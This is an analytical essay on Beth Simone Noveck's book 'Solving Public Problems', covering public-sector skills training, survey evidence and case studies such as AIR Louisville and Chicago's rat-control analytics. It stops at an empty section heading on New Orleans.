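# Beth Simone Noveck's "Solving Public Problems": public entrepreneurs, data and the repair of government

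## The book, the courses behind it and the idea of the public entrepreneur

Beth Simone Noveck's *Solving Public Problems: A Practical Guide to Fix Our Government and Change Our World* (2021) is a handbook for public servants, community leaders, students and activists who want to take a project in the public interest from an idea to a result. She argues that governments fail at much of what they attempt largely because the people in and around them lack skills that anyone can learn. In Northeastern University School of Law's *Professor Noveck's New Book Proposes Powerful Solutions to Contemporary Public Problems* (2021), she said the book is about the "vast gap between failing public institutions" and the many people already doing extraordinary things.

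Under President Obama, Noveck was the first US deputy chief technology officer and ran the White House Open Government Initiative. In 2018 Governor Phil Murphy appointed her New Jersey's first chief innovation officer. She also directs the Governance Lab (the GovLab), a research and training center that was at New York University when she wrote the book and later moved to Northeastern University. Her earlier books, *Wiki Government* (2009) and *Smart Citizens, Smarter State* (2015), are about using technology to bring outside knowledge into public agencies. *Solving Public Problems* is more about the person doing the work and what that person needs to know.

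### New Jersey's pandemic response

Noveck generalizes from work such as New Jersey's response to COVID-19, which she described in *The Innovative State* (2021), an essay that draws on the book. She led a team of engineers, designers and policy specialists in the state's Office of Innovation. With technology and staff on loan from a private company, they built a public information website in three days in March 2020, and it drew more than 75 million visits in roughly its first year. The content was harder to produce than the software. Editors from Princeton, Rutgers and other universities in the state rewrote the agencies' legal language in plain English and brought scattered information together.

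The team took another three days to build a site listing vacancies at essential businesses, and went on to post over fifty thousand jobs on it. Nobody could count deaths by race because the testing laboratories did not supply that data. Two state departments then shared their administrative records with each other in a day. Noveck says this would normally take a year or never happen.

Noveck also describes this work in the book. Christopher L. Atkinson, who reviewed it for *Public Organization Review* in *Theme-based Book Review* (2022), saw an indirect suggestion that all government should be this simple and effective. The figures are Noveck's own, and they count visits and postings, so they don't show how many people found work. The emergency also brought her team donated engineering help and departments willing to skip the usual delays, and an ordinary office can't count on either.

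### Who is a public entrepreneur?

Noveck calls people who work this way "public entrepreneurs". In the book she also writes of "public problem solvers", leaders who "recognize the need to work differently" to reach their goals. That passage appears in *Seven skills you need if you want to solve public problems*, from NYU Tandon, the engineering school that then housed the GovLab. She and Rod Glover of Monash University had given a fuller account in *Today's Problems, Yesterday's Toolkit* (2019), a report for the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG). The report describes a public entrepreneur as a public servant who tackles problems with innovative, data-driven and participatory methods, and who tolerates risk and early failure to achieve outcomes that improve people's lives. Noveck also applies the term to activists outside government.

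Noveck and Glover compare public entrepreneurs with business entrepreneurs, starting from *The Innovator's DNA*, a management book by Clayton Christensen and colleagues. The book attributes five learnable skills to innovative businesspeople: associating, questioning, observing, experimenting and networking. Public entrepreneurs can learn their skills too, but they aim to solve a public problem rather than make a profit, which changes their methods and their relationship with the people they serve. They are also more likely to have spent years in or around government than to be young founders. Nelson James, a student who helped produce one of Noveck's courses, drew another contrast in NYU Tandon's *NYU students and professor develop a free, online course to train problem-solvers*. He said the idea in private business is that you have to make something new, while the people he interviewed for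 the course stressed using tools that already exist.

A social entrepreneur, in the usual sense, founds a charity or company with a social aim. Noveck's public entrepreneur may be a mid-level official trying to change how an agency works, and need not found anything.

Noveck's public entrepreneur also differs from the "policy entrepreneur" of political science. In John Kingdon's 1984 theory of multiple streams, policy entrepreneurs are advocates who invest time and reputation in a proposal and wait for a chance to attach it to a problem that politicians care about. They may well have the solution before the problem. Noveck wants people to begin with the problem, work out the solution with those affected, and then stay to carry it out. Atkinson treats the two ideas as one when he writes that Noveck demands more policy entrepreneurship in government. They do overlap, since her public entrepreneurs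 also have to win allies, but persuasion is only part of the job she describes.

### Seven skills in twelve chapters

Atkinson counts seven major skills in the book, which he says generally guide its chapters. He names problem definition, human-centered design and data-analytical thinking. The titles of chapters 4 to 10 suggest the other four.

| Chapter | Skill | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
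| 4 | Problem definition | Narrowing a broad complaint to a specific, urgent problem that affects real people and can be resolved |
| 5 | Human-centered design | Interviewing and observing the people who live with the problem, then designing around what they need |
| 6 | Data-analytical thinking | Forming a hypothesis about the problem, finding the right data and using them to test it |
| 7 | Collective intelligence | Gathering knowledge and ideas from many people, often online, to understand or solve the problem |
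| 8 | Fast field scanning | Searching documents and asking people, quickly, for solutions already tried elsewhere |
| 9 | Implementation with partners | Putting the solution into practice together with other organizations |
| 10 | Evaluation and evolution | Testing whether the solution works and adapting it |

The three chapters before these introduce the public entrepreneur, discuss the crisis of trust in government, and sketch the path from idea to implementation. The last two chapters cover how people should learn to work differently and how to train the next generation of leaders.

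The list has changed over time. In 2019 Noveck and Glover arranged the work in five steps but surveyed officials about nine skills. The book has no separate chapter on three of these skills: behavioral insights (using psychology to shape policies and services), lean-agile working (developing a project in small, tested increments) and systems thinking (tracing how the parts of a system affect one another).

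### From coaching to mass training

Noveck had been teaching this material for years before the book appeared. The GovLab ran ten-week coaching programs for people who already had a project, with live online sessions that went from defining the problem to measuring impact. Noveck and Glover preferred coaching to classes because classes often leave people "feeling abandoned when they return to their desks", as they put it in the ANZSOG report.

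The book includes a worksheet from this period, the GovLab's Public Problem Solving Canvas, which dates from 2015 according to the OECD's *Public Problem Solving Canvas* page. Users answer twenty questions, first about the problem and the people it affects, then about their "Big Idea", and finally about a strategy they can act on. Atkinson was critical of much else but thought the canvas could help people who run public meetings.

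The GovLab next made a free lecture series, "Solving Public Problems with Data", for public servants with no training in data science. According to NYU Tandon's announcement, it had ten video lectures in three tracks (data science, data analytics and data policy), most given by specialists from universities and companies. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation paid for it as part of a program on criminal justice reform. The series was online by mid-2019, when Noveck and Glover recommended it to the officials they surveyed. By then New Jersey also had a free online program in ten innovation skills, open to 70,000 state employees, with in-person coaching for those who finished.

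The Governance Lab launched a free, twelve-part course with the same name as the book on February 1, 2021, according to NYU Tandon's *The Governance Lab launches online course in innovation for social good* (2021). Students get video lectures, readings, worksheets, self-assessments, a discussion forum and advice on writing letters and memos to win support for a project. The course also has interviews with thirty practitioners about how they carried out their own ideas. They include Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and Achim Steiner, then head of the United Nations Development Programme.

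InnovateUS, which a GovLab team runs, is the latest and by far the largest of these efforts. It offers free courses, workshops and coaching to public servants. The course closest to the book covers all seven of the book's skills, along with behavioral insights and new technologies. InnovateUS's *The Innovation Skills Accelerator* lists 15 modules and 26 lecture videos for it. InnovateUS reported that it gave the course to interns in the US federal government in 2023, and that 130 of them attended Noveck's 90-minute workshop on problem definition.

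InnovateUS has grown quickly since then. With $2 million from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, it planned to reach 50,000 learners in three years, according to the Burnes Center for Social Change, the Northeastern center that houses it. The center announced in *Impact Insider* (2025) that the total had passed 100,000 by the summer of 2025. Much of the recent demand is for training in the use of artificial intelligence rather than in the book's method. Such training accounts for nearly all the state and city partnerships listed for 2025 and 2026 in InnovateUS's *Upskilling the Public Sector*. Coaching continues on a small scale, in groups of about twenty who meet for three 90-minute workshops, according to Banin and Gambrell in *Reboot Weekly*.

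A count of people trained is weak evidence of what they did next. The closest thing to an evaluation comes from New York State, which gave 1,200 employees InnovateUS training together with an AI assistant. Of these, 90 percent said they understood AI better and 75 percent said the assistant saved them time, according to GovTech's *After Pilot, NYS Expands Staff AI Training to Over 100,000*. These results are self-reported and don't separate the effect of the course from that of the software. They also concern AI skills, so they can't show whether people who learn to define a problem or scan the field go on to solve problems. Trainers are well aware that people may not use what they learn. Noveck and Glover quote Leanne Douglas of BizLab, an Australian government academy for design skills, who writes that everyone has left a course excited and then failed to apply it at work.

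### The skills-gap argument

Noveck and Glover set out the argument for this training most fully in 2019. Trust in government is low. By the figures they cite, 31 percent of Australians trust their federal government. They hold that the distrust is based on real failures, such as the 2016 census, when officials had to shut the website down after repeated attacks. In their view, public servants use old methods on problems that nobody has clearly defined. Unlike companies, governments mostly don't treat innovation as something their staff can learn. Because individuals inside agencies decide how billions are spent and which issues get attention, Noveck and Glover hypothesize that training enough of them will change the institutions and that better results will restore trust.

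In her essay, Noveck later added the example of US public institutions, which signed contracts worth $100 million with the consultancy McKinsey in the first four months of the pandemic. She thinks this reflects at best a lack of confidence in officials' skills and at worst a loss of competence.

Most of the numbers come from two 2019 surveys. As a research fellow of the International City/County Management Association, Noveck asked over four hundred local officials in the United States about six skills and found that only half were using the new data-analytical or engagement skills. The GovLab's *ICMA Innovation Skills Survey* page gives the same starting hypothesis. The other survey, in Australia and New Zealand, was published with its full questionnaire and tables, so readers can examine it much more closely.

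The survey ran from June 12 to July 12, 2019 and drew 381 responses, nine in ten of them from Australia. About 80 percent of respondents were middle or senior managers. Each respondent saw six of the nine skills, chosen at random, with a definition and an example of each. For each skill, they reported whether, before the survey, they could explain it to others and whether they or their team had used it at work. They could also say that they wanted to know more. Further questions covered formal training.

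| Skill | Could explain it | Had used it (self or team) | Had formal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | 59% | 60% | 31% |
| Human-centered design | 62% | 45% | 20% |
| Data-analytical thinking | 55% | 59% | 25% |
| Open innovation (asking outsiders for help) | 51% | 44% | 8% |
| Behavioral insights | 65% | 41% | 24% |
| Lean-agile | 56% | 51% | 22% |
| Impact evaluation | 46% | 37% | 20% |
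| Evidence synthesis | 52% | 56% | 29% |
| Systems thinking | 45% | 52% | 19% |

Noveck and Glover summarize this by saying that knowledge of new ways of working "far outstrips practice". That is true of behavioral insights and human-centered design, but for four of the nine skills, more people had used the skill than could explain it. Noveck later writes in the essay that only one-third of the Australians, on average, used such skills, but the table's nine figures for use run from 37 to 60 percent and average 49. Her figure for training, between 8 and 30 percent, does match the table.

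Noveck and Glover acknowledge that the sample was self-selected. ANZSOG had invited officials to take part through an article by the two of them, *How to train and teach innovative 21st century public sector leadership* (2019), which argued that public services need to change their approach to innovation. Noveck and Glover argue that people who answer such a call are probably keener on new methods than their colleagues, which makes a low rate of use among them more striking. This is a fair point about use, but keen people will also be keener on training. Monash Lens' *To restore trust in government, we need to reinvent how the public service works* (2019) stressed that two in three of those who didn't know a skill wanted to learn more, a figure that probably overstates demand across the public service.

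The best evidence for training is a correlation. People with formal training in a skill had almost three times the odds of having used it as people without. When Noveck and Glover compared each person's trained skills with their untrained ones, the odds ratio rose to about four, which partly answers the concern that enthusiasts both train more and use more skills. But officials may get trained in skills their jobs already require, in which case using the skill would explain the training.

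People who could explain a skill were also more likely to use it if they saw their organization as collaborative. Only 40 percent of the non-executive staff who answered agreed that senior managers would take risks to support new ideas. Seventeen executives answered a separate question about what holds innovation back. They chose money and organizational culture most often, ahead of a lack of in-house expertise, though the group is too small to prove much.

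Atkinson rejects the skills-gap argument. He thinks most people are not trying to thwart the public interest, but fail to solve problems mainly for two other reasons. They can take in and process only so much information, a point he takes from the political scientist Herbert Simon. They also disagree about what the public interest is, and defending their own views of it leads to conflict. He also rejects the claim that government needs a new curriculum, because schools of public administration have long taught people to do this work.

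The first of these points may do the least damage to Noveck's argument. If officials understand too little, training them in data analysis and interviewing residents is a sensible response, because both help them understand more. Disagreement is harder to resolve through training. Noveck and Glover's own definition of a public problem includes a lack of consensus on what the problem is, and they grant that some problems are dilemmas with no solution that a large share of those affected will ever accept. But they have not shown that better methods settle such conflicts more often than old ones do. Neither the skill questions nor the workplace questions covered whether people agreed about what a policy was for.

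The survey partly supports each side of the argument about the schools. Respondents got 44 percent of their formal training at a school or university, and the three skills with the most training (problem definition, evidence synthesis and data-analytical thinking) came mainly through degrees. So universities teach part of the curriculum, although the tables don't separate public administration from other subjects. But hardly anyone had formal training in open innovation, and only a fifth had any in human-centered design.

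None of the survey questions measured whether trained officials solved more problems than untrained ones. Noveck and Glover do report one claim of that kind from Denver, which contends that its public works department saved a million dollars thanks to skills employees learned at the city's training academy. One employee there saved over $46,000 a year by no longer sending 11,000 reminder letters by certified mail. That saving is real, but it didn't require anyone to decide what the public interest was.

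## From defining a problem to spreading a solution

Despite the title of her book, Noveck aims for incremental progress. In a talk published by the Ralph Bunche Institute as *Solving Public Problems. A Discussion with Beth Noveck*, she conceded that "you can't actually solve public problems", because they change as soon as anyone starts work on them. At every stage, she wants people to combine data with the experience of those who live with the problem.

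AIR Louisville, an asthma project in Kentucky, shows what each step involves. Lawrence Jacobs mentions it among the book's examples in his review, *Hey, It's a Start!*, and the project's team published enough for others to check the results.

### Defining the problem

According to InnovateUS, users of the method narrow a broad complaint by forming a hypothesis about it, looking for root causes and then reframing it. They should end with a written statement of the narrower problem.

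Noveck saw a problem change in this way when she chaired New Jersey's task force on the future of work. The task force had based its assumptions on data about unemployment, COVID-19 and technology. It then used a free online tool to question 4,000 workers over two weeks. Noveck told the *Chicago Policy Review* that the workers were mainly concerned about the cost of retraining, healthcare and childcare while they attended class, rather than about robots taking their jobs.

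The complaint in Louisville was that the city kept ranking among the worst places in the country for people with breathing disorders. Smith and Combs (2017), in *Air Louisville Program Update*, trace the question of why to July 2011. That question was too broad to act on, so the team settled on a narrower one: where and when do residents use their rescue inhalers (which give quick relief), and what are the air, traffic and tree cover like there?

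Atkinson finds Noveck's account of this step idealistic and possibly simplistic, given how much trouble people have with it in practice. Noveck doesn't ignore the difficulty, since the contents list of the Spanish edition, *Cómo resolver problemas públicos* (Noveck, 2022), includes a section on why problem definition is so hard. But some complaints are much easier to narrow than others. One of Noveck's students noticed repeated car accidents outside his window and worked with his town to change the traffic pattern, as Toussaint (2021) reports in *This free online class will teach anyone how to solve societal problems*. Another was trying to improve opportunities for women in science and technology, where it is much less obvious what specifically to change.

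Narrowing the problem also determines which causes get attention. People who ask about air and traffic will look for solutions involving trees and trucks. Albert Rizzo, a lung specialist who advises the American Lung Association, pointed to a different cause when he commented on the Louisville results: patients often can't get the right medicine or aren't shown how to use it.

### Learning from the people affected

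Human-centered design comes next. Interviews and observation should produce an account of what people need, and often a first version of a service for them to try. Before building a website for transgender residents, Noveck's New Jersey team met with some of them to ask what they needed. It launched an early version, kept a group of residents involved and planned to revise the site within weeks.

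The Louisville team relied more on observation than on conversation. It gave residents inhaler sensors that record the time of each use, while their phones supply the location. *AIR Louisville*, the project's own entry on the OECD's innovation site, explains that the team had tried cheap air-quality sensors in 2014 and found the data too poor, so it used people as sensors instead. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (2018), which funded the main study, left out that failure and presented the air sensors as part of the success.

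Sensors can show that someone needed an inhaler at a particular junction at 6 p.m., but a project has to involve people in some other way to find out what they would like the city to do about it.

### Consultation, crowdsourcing and co-creation

Noveck's chapter on collective intelligence covers several ways of doing this, which differ in how much the public gets to decide. In a consultation, an agency asks people questions and keeps the decision to itself. During the pandemic New Jersey's Economic Development Authority sent questionnaires to small and medium-sized businesses to find out what support they needed, an example that Farrell and Weyl (2021) take from the book in *Can Big Tech Serve Democracy?*

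Crowdsourcing is an open call for knowledge or ideas that an agency lacks. Noveck helped develop Peer-to-Patent, in which volunteer experts gave the US Patent Office information to help it judge whether inventions deserved patents, though the office still made the decision.

In co-creation, the people affected help to design the solution and carry it out. Reykjavik's online platform comes closest of the three examples, since residents propose ways to spend public money and vote on the proposals, but those who vote for a project don't necessarily help to build it. Farrell and Weyl put participation at more than half of the city's population, while Noveck said in her talk that a fifth of residents help choose the issues that go to the mayor each month. The two figures may count different activities.

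By these definitions, AIR Louisville mostly crowdsourced data. The city held two summits to shape its policy recommendations, with officials, project partners, school health representatives, university researchers and visitors from three other cities. Residents' inhaler data informed the discussion, but this gave residents a much smaller role than designing the policy together would have.

Atkinson supports public involvement but knows from working in government that apathy is real, money for participation is scarce and fewer people come to events than officials would like. Reykjavik's numbers suggest that many more people will take part if they can do so quickly and online. Noveck also worries about getting too many comments. She told the *Chicago Policy Review* about technologists who were building an attractive site for residents without asking what the institution could use. She expected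 it to produce so many comments that officials would use none of them, leaving residents more distrustful. Her advice is to design the process around its purpose and to respect people's time. That advice addresses overload better than apathy, because a well-designed process can still attract only people who were already interested.

Crowds can also choose badly. Atkinson cites the online poll to name a British polar research ship, in which the public chose Boaty McBoatface. In her author's note, Noveck distinguishes what people know from their opinions, which misinformation and prejudice often distort, and wants institutions to draw on the knowledge. Peer-to-Patent fits this aim well because an examiner can check whether an earlier invention exists, but Reykjavik's platform doesn't because votes on how to spend money express preferences.

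### Scanning the field

Noveck once judged a competition in which a technologist proposed using software that analyzes language to fix a problem in government. Someone had already developed that solution a decade earlier. A field scan is meant to prevent such duplication, and should produce a list of possible solutions, some idea of the evidence for each, and a map of the people and organizations that have tried them.

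In the book excerpt, Noveck suggests starting with systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question that meet set criteria. Public clearinghouses collect these reviews by subject, such as education or health. She then suggests listing the standard solutions, adding newer ones that technology has made possible, and searching more widely, from government reports to YouTube. She also recommends asking who is doing the work as well as what has been done, since an informed person can save a newcomer days of reading.

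A scan can be quick. BehaviourWorks Australia, a research group at Monash University, usually takes three to eight weeks over a rapid review, while full systematic reviews often take two years or more. When New South Wales was deciding whether to pay people ten cents for each drink container they returned, the group reviewed research and data from 47 such schemes around the world. Noveck reports that the schemes recovered three quarters of containers on average, and that the state started its own in 2017.

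The average was useful to the state because it showed that deposit schemes can work in many places. But officials could not have learned from it how many of those containers people would have recycled anyway, or why some schemes did better than others. For that, they would need recovery rates from before each scheme began and details of how each one worked.

### Randomistas and contestistas

Many of the studies in these clearinghouses are randomized controlled trials (RCTs), which assign people by chance to receive a measure or not and then compare the groups. Noveck calls enthusiasts for RCTs "randomistas" and enthusiasts for prize competitions that invite anyone to propose a solution "contestistas". She thinks both groups are growing but moving further apart, and that a public entrepreneur should learn from both.

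Much of her case concerns the limits of RCTs. Most new solutions never get one, because their inventors lack the money and time to run a trial. Trials can show whether a solution worked, but not how it worked or whether people liked it, and they tend to test small changes. She also argues that accepting only RCTs would favor academics' ideas over those of communities and reproduce the underrepresentation of minority researchers.

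These are good reasons to look beyond trials when searching for ideas, but weaker reasons to believe that an untested idea works. Noveck says innovations from the field deserve attention "because they work in the real world for real people who use them", but the user is still trying to find out whether they work. She also complains that the first RCT on a subject tends to exaggerate the effect, which is an argument for running a second RCT.

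The city challenge in San Pedro, near Monterrey in Mexico, produced a policy idea that no trial would have produced. According to *City Challenges*, residents owned an average of 1.34 cars each, and 85 percent of schoolchildren were driven to school individually. In October 2016 the municipality asked the public how to reduce the time children spent on these journeys. The GovLab helped to run the project and combined the open call with training to turn ideas into workable policies. Apolitical reports that the recommendations led the city to discourage parents from driving a single child to school. To know whether fewer children now came by car, the city would have to count them before and after the change, and preferably compare them with children at schools the policy didn't reach.

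Noveck uses Moving to Opportunity to argue against relying on RCTs. In the 1990s the US government offered some families a rent subsidy if they moved to a less poor neighborhood. The first results showed no detectable economic effect after four to seven years. Noveck says the program would have seemed a failure, but research a decade later found large economic benefits for the children. She concludes that a policy can "fail" an RCT and still be promising.

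But that later research used the same RCT. In 2016 the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz followed up the families the government had originally assigned by lottery. The gains went to children who had moved before the age of 13, many of whom had been too young to have earnings when the first results came out. Random assignment also makes the finding convincing. Without it, a skeptic could say that the most determined parents had moved and that their children would have done well anywhere. So the case is a stronger argument for following people longer, and for looking at children separately from their parents, than it is against trials.

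Atkinson's view that the book may put too much emphasis on RCTs is a little surprising. Noveck argues in the excerpt against depending on them, and the longest section of the field-scan chapter in the Spanish edition, at about 23 pages, is on finding evidence in experience. He may have been thinking of how often RCTs come up, since Noveck tells readers to start with clearinghouses full of them. That seems like the right place to look first.

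### Will it work here?

Noveck writes that a solution that worked "there" may not work "here". Her main advice is to ask the people involved, because they know of conditions that researchers may not have recorded. In 2019 the GovLab and the International Labour Organization gathered more than sixty professionals to identify new ways of enforcing workplace protections, then assessed dozens of the possible solutions through structured interviews. The health-policy expert John Lavis used discussion groups in six African countries, where 530 people received summaries of the evidence on seventeen topics. Researchers, officials and others affected then discussed how to apply the evidence.

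A user can start by working out why the solution succeeded in the original place. For a deposit scheme, the likely reasons include a payment large enough to bother with and return points close to people's homes. The user then checks whether each condition holds locally, with the people who would use or run the scheme. Where the answer is unclear, a small pilot is better than a guess. If a condition is missing, the user can change the design or drop the idea.

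### Finding partners

Good ideas often stall because nobody with the power to use them is involved. Noveck describes students who designed a new beehive to help the European honeybee but didn't know how to get cities to adopt it. At this step, users identify organizations with the money, authority or skills they lack. They also break the work into milestones and write a theory of change, which sets out how the planned activities should lead to the result.

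AIR Louisville had twelve outside partners: seven employers, a health insurer, three medical providers and an advocacy group. In the core group, a city office coordinated the departments, a local nonprofit recruited participants, and Propeller Health, which makes the inhaler sensors, managed and analyzed the data. The team held 35 meetings with potential partners in the first year.

Its advice to others is to settle at the start what each party will get from the project. Residents got free sensors and personal feedback, and the city got detailed data. Propeller was paid and could show on a large scale that its product worked. The bargain was reasonable, but it gave Propeller, which analyzed the results, a stake in them.

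### Testing the result

Evaluation should produce evidence of whether the solution worked and a decision to expand, change or end it. Noveck recommends starting with a pilot. She also favors "social auditing", in which the people a policy is meant to help report on whether it is working.

Louisville piloted 300 inhaler sensors in 2012, and the main study then enrolled 1,147 residents. In April 2018, Meredith Barrett of Propeller and her colleagues published results in *Health Affairs* for the 497 who had used the sensors for at least 60 days. Medscape Medical News' *Community Collaboration Improves Asthma Control* (2018) reports that use of rescue inhalers fell by 78 percent among participants with twelve months of follow-up. Average daytime use fell from 0.76 times a day in the first week to 0.18 after a year, and the share of days without symptoms rose from 62 to 90 percent.

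The study had no comparison group. People tend to sign up for an asthma program when their asthma is bad, and many would have improved anyway. More than half of those in the analysis had poorly controlled asthma at the start. The project acknowledged that some people stopped using the device early and benefited less, so results for those who stayed a full year will look better than results for all participants. Three of the five named authors worked for Propeller.

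RCTs of the same sensors give a better idea of the effect, which is probably real but much smaller than 78 percent. Merchant and colleagues assigned 495 patients to Propeller's system or to usual care. Rescue inhaler use fell by 0.41 puffs a day with the system and by 0.31 without it, according to *A Patient-Centered Mobile Health System That Supports Asthma Self-Management (breathe)*. The drop with usual care was about three quarters as large. *A Clinical Perspective on the Role of Electronic Devices in Monitoring* notes that the two groups didn't differ significantly in overall asthma control, although patients whose asthma was uncontrolled at the start gained more with the system. In a 2021 trial of 100 patients, days without a rescue inhaler rose by 19 percent with the sensors and 6 percent without, according to *Clinical Impact of Electronic Monitoring Devices of Inhalers in Adults with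 Asthma*.

This is also a case where Noveck's two camps need each other. A trial alone would have shown that the sensors help patients a bit, but it would not have produced a map of where the city's air was making people ill. The Louisville map showed three hot spots of inhaler use, all in areas with industry, heavy traffic and high pollution. The team recommended that developers replace 45 percent of the trees they remove, up from 15 percent, and that the city route diesel trucks away from the worst-affected neighborhoods, as Xconomy's *Research Shows How Inhaler Data Help Patients Breathe, Cities Plan* (2018) reports. The team also wanted zoning rules to keep housing and schools away from sources of pollution.

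Those policies can't explain the fall in inhaler use, because they were still under debate when the study came out. Smith and Combs estimated that increasing tree cover across the region from 31 to 40 percent would reduce inhaler use by less than 1 percent, or by 2 percent if the city concentrated on high-risk areas. They estimated that cutting traffic-related pollution by a fifth overall, and by half in those areas, would reduce inhaler use by 5 percent and save about $1.2 million a year in medical costs. These effects are modest, but cleaner air would reach everyone with asthma in the county, not only people with a sensor.

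### Spreading the solution

Noveck warns against "pilotitis", the habit of running pilots that never become normal practice. Some solutions spread easily because others can copy them at little cost. The founders of Ushahidi, a website that mapped witnesses' reports of violence after Kenya's 2007 election, gave the software away. Noveck says more than 150,000 activists have since used it, for example to find victims of Haiti's 2010 earthquake.

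AIR Louisville is harder to copy. Rizzo thought it involved too many people and resources to repeat easily, and that each part had needed a couple of champions to push it forward. He and another outside specialist also doubted that other cities would see the same benefit. Louisville's air is unusually dirty, so the city had more room to improve, and planting trees may not suit a city with different triggers. Barrett, who hoped to repeat the project elsewhere, told Chief Healthcare Executive that policy changes far more slowly than researchers can collect data.

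A city that wanted to try could start with a few hundred sensors, as Louisville did. If it had more volunteers than sensors, it could choose by lottery who got one first and ask the rest to wait a year. The people waiting would be the comparison group that Louisville lacked, at almost no extra cost.

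## Data and algorithms in government

Data-analytical thinking, the third of the book's seven skills, means testing a hypothesis against data. For example, officials who think bad lighting causes the accidents at a junction could compare accidents by day and by night before buying new lamps. In *The Innovative State*, Noveck writes of using data to "confirm" the hypothesis, an unfortunate word because people who look only for confirmation can usually find some. In the GovLab's *Data Analytical Thinking and Methods I*, Julia Lane teaches officials to start with a testable hypothesis and to ask which data are missing and how far the measurements might be wrong.

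Noveck opens the book's chapter on data with William Bruce Cameron's remark that "not everything that can be counted counts". The Spanish edition has a section on why data alone are not enough, about two pages on validating data and ten on what can go wrong. Her essay covers the opportunities more fully than the risks.

### Past, present and future

Noveck wants officials to use data to understand the past, act in the present and forecast the future. They can look back to find out whether a policy worked and for whom. For example, the US housing department changed a rent assistance formula it had used for four decades, citing research on children whose families had moved to less poor neighborhoods.

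Officials can now match people with help they are entitled to. Noveck told the *Chicago Policy Review* that agencies delivering services digitally can see immediately who is getting a benefit and who isn't, whereas they once had to wait years for a study.

Forecasts help officials prepare. Officials might predict which patients will often need the emergency room, or use reports of coughs and fevers to anticipate demand for hospital beds, as New Jersey did during the pandemic.

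Each use of data needs its own check. Officials judging a past policy need a comparison group, those matching people to benefits need accurate records, and those making forecasts need to check them against what later happens.

### Big data, designed data and found data

Big data are data sets too large for traditional methods of storage or processing. Noveck describes them by their volume, velocity and variety. Volume is the amount of data. The world created 12 zettabytes in 2015 (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), and Noveck cites a forecast of 163 for 2025. Velocity is the speed at which people and machines produce, analyze and use data. Variety is the range of forms data take, including text, images and video that are not arranged in tables.

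Her main examples involve much less data than this. Chicago's 311 line for non-emergency services receives about 4 million inquiries a year, according to *Using Predictive Analytics to Combat Rodents in Chicago*, from Harvard's Data-Smart City Solutions program. Twelve years of such records would fit on an ordinary computer. Most agencies could probably start with records they already have.

The difference between designed and found data matters more for these projects. Researchers collect designed data, such as a census, in order to analyze them. Found data are left over from another activity, like the credit card purchases that the JPMorgan Chase Institute uses to study platforms such as Uber. Found data cost little, but they cover only what the original activity required. A city logs complaints about rats so that it can send crews, so the log shows where people complained rather than how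 many rats there are.

### How a model ranks sites for inspection

Machine learning is software that infers rules from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In the most common form, supervised learning, the examples come with known answers, or labels. Noveck compares this to teaching a child arithmetic with sums whose answers the teacher knows.

One of Noveck's examples is restaurant inspection in Chicago, which had more than 15,000 food establishments and three dozen inspectors. The city built an algorithm to predict food-safety violations. She says it made inspections 25 percent more effective, but doesn't say how the city measured effectiveness.

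To see how such a ranking can help, suppose a city has records of 1,000 past restaurant inspections. For each restaurant, it knows whether inspectors had found an earlier violation and whether anyone had recently complained about garbage nearby.

| Restaurants with | Past inspections | Serious violations found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier violation and garbage complaint | 100 | 40 | 40% |
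| Earlier violation only | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Garbage complaint only | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Neither | 500 | 30 | 6% |

The city now has another 1,000 restaurants with the same mix, and time to inspect 300 of them. If inspectors chose at random, they would expect to find 45 violations, or 15 percent of 300. If they worked down the ranking, they would visit the top two groups and expect to find 90. A real model may combine dozens of factors, but the city uses the scores in the same way.

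The inspectors would still miss about 60 violations in the other 700 restaurants. If they never visited those restaurants, the city would also have no new results from them to correct the model with, so it should keep some visits random.

### Health insurance in Louisiana

Louisiana used a much simpler method to enroll people in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to Noveck, nearly 900,000 people in the state received food benefits, and the health department used those records to enroll 105,000 of them. They answered four yes-or-no questions instead of filling in a separate application. She says this saved the state about $1.5 million in administrative costs, or about $14 per person enrolled.

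Her source is a June 2016 state press release announcing the plan's approval, which is weak evidence of what the plan achieved. Some of the 105,000 would have applied anyway, but they still benefited because they were spared the paperwork. Louisiana was also expanding Medicaid at the time. Without that political decision, officials could have matched the same records and found far fewer people to enroll.

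### Rats in Chicago

Chicago received more than 25,000 complaints about rodents in 2011. Noveck describes how the city then worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Event and Pattern Detection Lab on twelve years of 311 records, which covered rat sightings and related problems such as overflowing bins and vacant buildings. She presents the project as an opportunity and doesn't report whether it reduced the number of rats.

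The researchers looked for events that tend to come before rat complaints. In some parts of the city, a garbage complaint was followed by more calls about rats in the same area over the next seven days, according to Data-Smart City Solutions. The records also supported the baiting crews' long-held belief that rats appear after a water main breaks. In October 2013 the city began a pilot that used 31 kinds of 311 data to schedule the crews.

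In StateTech's *Chicago Leverages 311 and Big Data to Tackle Its Rat Problems* (2014), a spokeswoman reported a 20 percent improvement in the delivery of rodent services, and the city extended the schedule to all its baiting crews. The figure probably refers to time, because the city said, according to CBS News, that crews were spending 20 percent more of their day setting bait. That may be a useful saving, but the figure measures work done and could rise without any fall in the number of rats.

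Requests for rodent control dropped by 15 percent in 2013, but Mayor Rahm Emanuel announced that drop in July, three months before the pilot began. He credited it to extra preventive baiting the year before.

The researchers had planned a better test, a randomized controlled trial that would compare the model's predictions with what the crews saw. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Heinz College Researchers Partner with City of Chicago* (2014), the lab's Daniel Neill was still describing what would follow "if our experiment is successful". The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DSS's Rat Abatement Program* (2026) reports that a Carnegie Mellon researcher later told auditors the city had mishandled the trial. The researcher said that the city's contact person had left and that its lawyers had not worked constructively with the university's. This is one side's account, but the city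 told the auditors that it no longer had the records. There is therefore no measured effect on rats to report.

The project doesn't seem to have changed the city's habits for long either. Between July 2023 and July 2024, crews mainly put poison where people had complained, roughly in the order the complaints arrived. They noted rat holes, tall weeds and damaged garbage carts on paper sheets, which managers said nobody used. The department says it has improved since. It has also promised to survey rat activity and measure whether its work is effective, though some of this depends on funding, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Can’t Keep Trying to Poison Its Way Out of Rat Problem* (2026).

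Chicago had capable researchers and plenty of data but no way to keep the work going when one person left, a good example of the "pilotitis" Noveck warns about.

### Murders in New Orleans

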